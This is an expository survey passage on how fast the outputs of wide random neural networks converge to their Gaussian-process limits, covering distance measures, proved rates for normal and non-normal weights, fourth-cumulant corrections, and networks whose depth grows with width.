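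Matthews and colleagues drew ten normally distributed inputs with four coordinates each and passed them through 2,000 random ReLU networks with C_W = 0.8 and C_b = 0.2. They compared the 2,000 resulting vectors of ten outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process at the same inputs, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the averages of a test function under the two distributions. The test functions come from a class of smooth functions of limited size. Let F and F' be output vectors from two independent networks, and G and G' two independent draws from the Gaussian process. The square of the discrepancy is

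E[k(F, F')] + E[k(G, G')] − 2E[k(F, G)]

with k(u, v) = exp(−2|u − v|²). This function k defines the class of test functions and has nothing to do with the network's own kernel.

At every depth, the discrepancy fell as the networks got wider. Deeper networks had a larger discrepancy at a given width, and it fell more slowly as width increased. The same happened when the layers had unequal widths, such as 50, 100 and 150 units, or 150, 100 and 50.

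The discrepancy has no natural unit. Matthews and colleagues also plotted, for comparison, the discrepancy between two Gaussian processes whose length scales differ by a factor of two, but that comparison doesn't give the error in a probability or a prediction. The experiment also used only one pair of variances. With C_W = 0.8, a ReLU network is well inside the ordered phase, where depth affects the error differently than on the edge of chaos.

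### Distances between distributions

The theorems use distances that are easier to interpret, and three of these distances compare probabilities. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The convex distance is the largest difference over convex sets only, which on a line are the intervals, and the Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference over sets of the form "at most t".

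Wasserstein distances compare values instead. They are defined by pairing every draw from one distribution with a draw from the other, without changing either distribution. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired draws that any pairing can achieve. The 2-Wasserstein distance minimizes the root mean square distance, so it is never smaller than the 1-Wasserstein distance.

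The choice matters. Take the earlier example of 10,000 hidden units that each output 1 or −1, with random-sign output weights and no bias, whose possible outputs are 0.02 apart. Compared with a standard normal variable, the distances are:

| Distance | Value |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | 0.004 |
| Convex | 0.008 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.005 |
| Total variation | 1 |

The total variation distance is 1 at every width, because the network's output always lies in a finite set of values, and a normal variable falls in that set with probability 0. A normal output bias would smooth the output and bring the distance below 1.

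Wasserstein distances are in the units of the output, so they shrink if the output shrinks. The other three do not change when both distributions are rescaled.

### The first bounds for deep networks

*Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) credits Basteri and Trevisan with the first error bound for deep networks. They proved in 2022 that, with normal weights and a Lipschitz activation function, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the distribution of a width-n network's outputs at finitely many inputs and its Gaussian limit is at most of order n^(−1/2).

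For one input, the output given the last hidden layer is normal with a variance S that depends on that layer. The output therefore has the same distribution as √S Z, where Z is standard normal and independent of S. The limit is √q Z, where q is the limiting variance. If we use the same Z for both, they differ by (√S − √q)Z. Since S typically differs from q by an amount of order n^(−1/2), so do the paired values.

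With k > 1 inputs, S becomes a covariance matrix and the argument uses its matrix square root. The constant in the bound then depends on the inputs. For one hidden layer and polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues show that this constant grows at most like √k. The bound is then of order √(k/n), so it is informative only if the network has more hidden units than there are inputs.

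### Why the error is really of order 1/n

Using the same Z is convenient but wasteful. In some networks S is too large and in others too small, and across the whole population these errors mostly cancel. To see this, take a test function g and let u(s) be the average of g(√s Z). The average of g over networks is E[u(S)], and by Taylor's formula

E[u(S)] ≈ u(q) + u'(q) E[S − q] + ½ u''(q) E[(S − q)²]

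In a ReLU network without biases and with C_W = 2, the mean of S is exactly q, so the middle term vanishes. In general this term is of order 1/n. The last term is also of order 1/n, because it contains the variance of S. Averaging over Z makes u smooth even if g jumps, so the argument also works for probabilities of sets.

Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, used this conditional normality to bound the distance between the output of a network of width n and its Gaussian limit. At one input and any fixed depth, the total variation and 1-Wasserstein distances are at most of order 1/n, provided the weights are normal and the activation function satisfies mild conditions. They also proved that no faster rate is possible.

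A ReLU network with one hidden layer, C_W = 2, no biases and output variance 1 shows why. S has variance 5/n. The expected cosine of the output is E[exp(−S/2)], which exceeds the value for a standard normal variable, exp(−1/2), by about 0.38/n. Since the cosine is between −1 and 1, the total variation distance is at least half of this difference, or about 0.19/n.

For the same network, one can compare the general bound with the two pairings. All the numbers are 2-Wasserstein distances or bounds on them:

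| Width | General bound, √(5/n) | Pairing with the same Z | Best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0011 | 0.0000015 |

The last column uses the approximation 1.53/n, which comes from the fourth moment of the output.

For several inputs, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues proved only a rate of n^(−1/2) in the convex distance, and conjectured that the true rate was 1/n. Later in 2023, Trevisan proved a rate of 1/n in Wasserstein distances for Lipschitz activation functions. In 2025, Celli and Peccati proved the 1/n rate in total variation distance, which settles the conjecture because the convex distance is never larger than total variation.

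These faster bounds assume that the limiting covariance matrix is invertible, which means that no linear combination of the outputs has zero variance in the limit. A ReLU network without biases violates this at the inputs x and 2x, because the second output is always twice the first. Two inputs that are merely close together satisfy the condition, but the constant in the bound can be very large.

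### A corrected normal curve

If a single number accounts for most of the error, it should be possible to correct for it. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, do this with the fourth cumulant κ, which is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance. For an output of variance 1 they multiply the normal density by

1 + (κ/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)

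For normal weights without biases, the total variation distance to the corrected distribution is provably of order 1/n² instead of 1/n. The theorem also covers several inputs and outputs, with a polynomial in several variables.

For ReLU networks with C_W = 2 and L hidden layers of width n,

κ = 3[(1 + 5/n)^L − 1]

which is about 15L/n if L is much smaller than n. When Nica and Ortmann simulated networks of width 100 with two, four and eight hidden layers, using almost 17 million draws for each depth, the corrected density matched the results better than the normal one.

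The correction also gives the size of the original error. For small κ, the total variation distance from the normal distribution is about 0.058κ, or 0.88L/n for these ReLU networks. Reducing it to 1% at a single input requires a width of about 88 times the number of hidden layers, or roughly 880 for a network with ten hidden layers.

Rare events are more sensitive to finite width. With four hidden layers of 100 units, the corrected density gives a probability of 0.7% that the output is more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a normal variable. The correction fails in very deep networks. At width 100, it makes the density negative near x = 1.7 once there are 18 or more hidden layers.

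### Weights that are not normal

Without normal weights, the output is no longer exactly normal once the hidden layers are fixed. The final sum then adds its own error, which can be larger than the error from the random variance. For example, the sum of n exponential variables, shifted to mean zero and divided by √n, is negative with probability 0.513 instead of 0.5 at n = 100, and the excess shrinks like n^(−1/2). A theorem that allows such weights therefore cannot give a faster rate.

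Earlier bounds for deep networks were far from this rate. In 2025 Balasubramanian and Ross bounded the 1-Wasserstein distance at finitely many inputs by order n^(−1/6) for one hidden layer, but their bound shrinks more slowly as depth increases. With three hidden layers of equal width it is at best about order n^(−1/216), so halving it requires a network about 2^216 times as wide.

Celli's *Wide neural networks with general weights* proves a convergence rate of n^(−1/2) at any fixed depth. The theorem assumes a Lipschitz activation function, normally distributed biases with positive variance, and independent weights from one distribution. For one input, it bounds the Kolmogorov and 1-Wasserstein distances (the abstract lists total variation instead of Kolmogorov). For several inputs, it bounds the convex distance under further conditions on the covariance matrix and the average slope of the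 activation function.

The price is a strong condition on the tails of the weights. With L hidden layers, the moment of order 5·2^(L+1) must be finite for one input, and that of order 5·2^(L+2) for several:

| Hidden layers | One input | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20th moment | 40th moment |
| 2 | 40th moment | 80th moment |
| 3 | 80th moment | 160th moment |

Uniform weights satisfy this condition at any depth. Student t weights with ten degrees of freedom do not satisfy it even for one hidden layer, although they have finite variance and the Gaussian limit holds.

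Celli's bound has explicit constants throughout, unlike most others. For one hidden layer and one input, the numerical factors alone multiply to more than 10^23. Since a Kolmogorov distance never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only for widths above about 10^46, unless the remaining factors are tiny. The bound is useful for tracking how the error depends on depth and the variances, but not for choosing a width.

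### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Giovagnini and colleagues need only third moments, but they assume normal first-layer weights and bounded, smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Their results concern a single input.

The proof replaces the network's weights with normal ones, one matrix at a time, from the output weights down to the weights into the second hidden layer. After the last replacement, every weight is normal, so the known bounds for normal weights apply.

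Within a matrix, the proof replaces the outgoing weights of one unit at a time. As in Lindeberg's argument, only the third-order Taylor terms remain, so n replacements together change the average of a test function by order n^(−1/2).

But the weights of one unit feed every unit in the next layer. If that layer has m units with pre-activations z_1, …, z_m, there are m³ third-order derivatives, or a million when m = 100. This is why the simplest estimate contains a cube.

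The order of the replacements solves the problem. Because the weights above are already normal, the pre-activations of the layer above are normal once z_1, …, z_m are known, and their variance is, apart from the bias,

(C_W/m)[σ(z_1)² + … + σ(z_m)²]

The rest of the network therefore depends on z_1, …, z_m only through this average. Changing one of them moves the average by order 1/m, and a third derivative with respect to three different units is of order 1/m³. There are about m³ such derivatives, so their sum stays bounded. Derivatives that involve the same unit two or three times are larger, but there are correspondingly fewer. If the replacement started at the bottom of the network instead, the weights above would not be normal and this simplification could not be used.

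### How normal biases help

Each stage of the proof needs derivatives with respect to a variance s, and each of these requires two derivatives of the test function. For instance, if u(s) is the average of g(√s Z), then u'(s) is half the average of g''(√s Z). Three derivatives at one layer become six at the next and twelve at the one after. For networks without biases, Giovagnini and colleagues therefore assume that the activation function has 3·2^(L−1) bounded derivatives, which is twelve for three hidden layers.

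With normal biases, three are enough at any depth. A bias adds C_b to the variance, so the variance is at least C_b. Take g(x) = |x|. Without a bias, u(s) = √(2s/π), whose slope is infinite at s = 0. With a bias, u(s) = √(2(s + C_b)/π), whose slope is at most 1/√(2πC_b), or 1.8 for C_b = 0.05. The smoothness comes from the normal distribution of the bias, so the test function need not be smooth. It can even be discontinuous, which gives a bound of order n^(−1/2) in total variation as well as in the 1-Wasserstein distance.

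### The rate in the 2-Wasserstein distance

For the 2-Wasserstein distance, the paper by Giovagnini and colleagues contains two different rates. The introduction has approximately n^(−1/4). The displayed theorems have a term

(1/√n_1 + … + 1/√n_(L−1))^(1/4)

which for equal widths is of order n^(−1/8). At width 10,000 these are 0.1 and 0.32.

The proof supports the introduction. It bounds the distance by the square roots of E[(S − q)²] and E[(S − q)⁴], where S is again the conditional variance of the output and q is its limit. Both expectations are at most of order n^(−1/2), so their square roots are at most of order n^(−1/4), and the exponent outside the brackets should be 1/2. With one hidden layer, the sum is empty and the rate is n^(−1/2).

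Even n^(−1/4) is probably too pessimistic. The proof estimates the errors in E[S] and E[S²] separately, so it loses the cancellation between them in E[(S − q)²]. The step for the output weights uses their fourth moment, although the stated assumption is only a finite third moment.

Giovagnini and colleagues also simulated networks with three hidden layers, sigmoid units and Laplace-distributed weights, at widths n from 16 to 8,192. The measured distances fell with width, but the plots are weak evidence about the rate because the number of samples also grew in proportion to the width, from 800 to 409,600. Sampling noise alone therefore falls like n^(−1/2). Even draws from the exact limit would show a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.03 with 800 samples and 0.0014 with 409,600.

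### Whole functions

The proved rates are slower for whole functions. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues obtained a rate of n^(−1/8) for networks of any fixed depth with normal weights and smooth activation functions. They measured distance by the largest difference over a bounded region of inputs, including differences in the function's derivatives. Halving this bound requires a network 256 times as wide. Other researchers had proved a rate of n^(−1/2) for one hidden layer, but only for inputs on a sphere.

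In October 2026, Wiederhold and colleagues proved a bound of order n^(−1/2) on the 2-Wasserstein distance between the network and its Gaussian limit, for inputs in any closed and bounded set. The bound measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference on that set. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed parameters and a polynomial activation function.

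They start from Basteri and Trevisan's bound for a finite list of inputs, which grows like the square root of the number of inputs. Dividing by that square root gives a bound on the error per input that no longer grows with the number of inputs. They then make the list denser until it fills the region, and the error per input becomes the root-mean-square difference between the two functions.

In general, a small root-mean-square difference does not rule out a tall, narrow spike. Polynomials of limited degree cannot have such spikes, because on an interval the largest absolute value of a polynomial of degree r is at most r + 1 times its root mean square. For quadratics this factor is 3, whatever the width of the network.

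This also limits what the theorem adds, because a polynomial of degree r in one variable is determined by its values at r + 1 points. For these networks, convergence at finitely many inputs therefore differs little from convergence as a function. The difference is greater for tanh and ReLU, to which the theorem does not apply.

### Networks that reuse weights

Agazzi and colleagues extended the error bounds to tensor programs in July 2026. Assuming normal weights and Lipschitz functions, they obtain bounds of order n^(−1/2) in every p-Wasserstein distance. The theorem covers recurrent networks, and an extension of the tensor program language covers attention layers like those in transformers.

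The proof goes through the program line by line. Like Yang's, it uses the fact that a reused matrix with normal entries is still normally distributed given its earlier products with vectors. The mean and covariance of the next product then depend only on averages of products between earlier vectors. Agazzi and colleagues bound the errors in these averages and then pair the finite and infinite programs by using the same normal noise in both.

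Unlike the bounds for the output, this one compares whole hidden layers, after dividing each vector by the square root of its number of entries. For a whole layer, n^(−1/2) is the best possible rate. In the second hidden layer of the ReLU network with C_W = 2 and no biases, for example, the mean square of the n pre-activations has a variance of about 7/n, of which 5/n comes from the randomness of the variance that the units share. For n independent normal variables, it would be 2/n. Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the difference remains visible at any width.

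The total variation distance between this layer and n independent normal variables stays above about 0.29 as n grows, because the distributions of their mean squares alone differ by that much. For any fixed number of units in the layer, the distance does tend to zero.

### Depth that grows with width

All these bounds keep the depth fixed. A linear network shows what can happen when it grows. Let σ(z) = z, with normal weights and no biases, and let all L hidden layers have width n. Suppose the pre-activations in one layer are independent normal variables with variance s. Then the conditional variance in the next layer is

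S = (C_W s/n)(ξ_1² + … + ξ_n²)

where the ξ_j are independent standard normal variables. The mean of S is C_W s. Squaring the sum gives n terms ξ_j⁴ with mean 3 and n(n − 1) products with mean 1, so

E[S²] = C_W² s² (3n + n(n − 1))/n² = C_W² s² (1 + 2/n)

Each hidden layer thus multiplies the mean of the squared variance by an extra factor of 1 + 2/n. Given S, the output has fourth moment 3S². Its overall fourth moment is therefore

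3(1 + 2/n)^L

times its squared variance. For ReLU with C_W = 2, the same calculation has 5 in place of 2, as in the formula of Nica and Ortmann. A normal variable has 3.

| Width n | Hidden layers L | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.66 | 4.89 |
| 100 | 100 | 21.7 | 394 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.06 | 3.15 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 22.2 | 445 |

The third and fifth rows are similar, although the widths differ by a factor of 100, because L/n is 1 in both. If L and n grow together with L/n tending to α, the factor (1 + 2/n)^L tends to e^(2α). Widening the network helps only if it makes L/n smaller. Hanin has found the same ratio in an expansion for more general activation functions. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) describes depth divided by width as the effective expansion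 parameter in that work.

### The limit at a fixed ratio

For ReLU networks with C_W = 2 and no biases, the whole limiting distribution at one input is known. Hanin proved, as Celli reports, that the output tends to

√(2|x|²/n_0) · Z_1 · exp(−μ + √μ Z_2), with μ = 5α/4

where Z_1 and Z_2 are independent standard normal variables.

The exponential comes from the conditional variance, which each layer multiplies by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. For large n, the logarithm of this factor has mean about −5/(2n) and variance about 5/n. By the central limit theorem, adding L of these logarithms gives a normal variable with mean −5α/2 and variance 5α. Taking the square root of the variance halves the logarithm, so the standard deviation of the output is multiplied by exp(−μ + √μ Z_2).

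The limit is normal if α = 0. Otherwise it is a mixture of normal distributions whose standard deviation is itself random. With the variance of the output scaled to 1, it behaves as follows:

| Ratio α | Fourth moment | Median of the random standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 445 | 0.29 |

At α = 1, most networks have outputs much smaller than the kernel implies, but a few have outputs large enough to keep the variance at 1. C_W = 2 therefore keeps the variance stable on average over networks, but it does not keep the signal stable in a typical very deep network.

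For linear networks with normal weights, the limit is known for any number of inputs and outputs, and is again a mixture of normal distributions if α is positive. Much less is known about ReLU networks with several inputs.

### Away from the edge of chaos

Errors in the variance accumulate on the edge of chaos because later layers don't correct them. Adding biases and using a smaller C_W makes later layers shrink these errors. In a ReLU network with the variances that Matthews and colleagues used, each layer's variance is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the previous layer's, apart from new random error, so an error shrinks to 40% of its size with each further layer. As depth increases, the fourth moment at a single input settles at about (3 + 2.9/n) times the squared variance instead of growing exponentially.

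The slope of the output as the input moves in some direction can still be far from normal. The biases drop out of the slope, which passes through each ReLU unit with probability one half. By the same calculation as before, its fourth moment is 3(1 + 5/n)^L times its squared variance, for any C_W and any C_b. So a deep ReLU network can be close to normal at each input and still be far from a Gaussian process in how it changes between inputs.

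For tanh networks with C_W = 1 between hidden layers, Dick and colleagues bound the slope directly instead of comparing it with a Gaussian process. If the width is at least of order L³n_0², up to logarithms, then with high probability the slope stays below a constant times √n_0 throughout the unit cube, regardless of depth. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices would give a bound that grows exponentially with depth.

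### General activation functions and weights

Celli proved the first Gaussian limit for growing depth that allows both general Lipschitz activation functions and non-normal weights. The error tends to zero if the depth grows no faster than a small enough multiple of (log n)^(1/3), where n is the width, and the high moments of the weights do not grow too quickly, a condition that all bounded weights meet. The depth can therefore grow only extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, (log n)^(1/3) is 2.7 for a million units and 3.4 for a trillion.

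The true limit on depth is much higher in the cases where exact calculations are possible. For normal weights on the edge of chaos, Celli obtains bounds of order √(L/n), where L is the depth and n the width, for linear and ReLU networks at one input and for linear networks at several inputs. These bounds still go to zero as the width grows if the depth grows like √n, which would mean about 1,000 layers at a width of a million.
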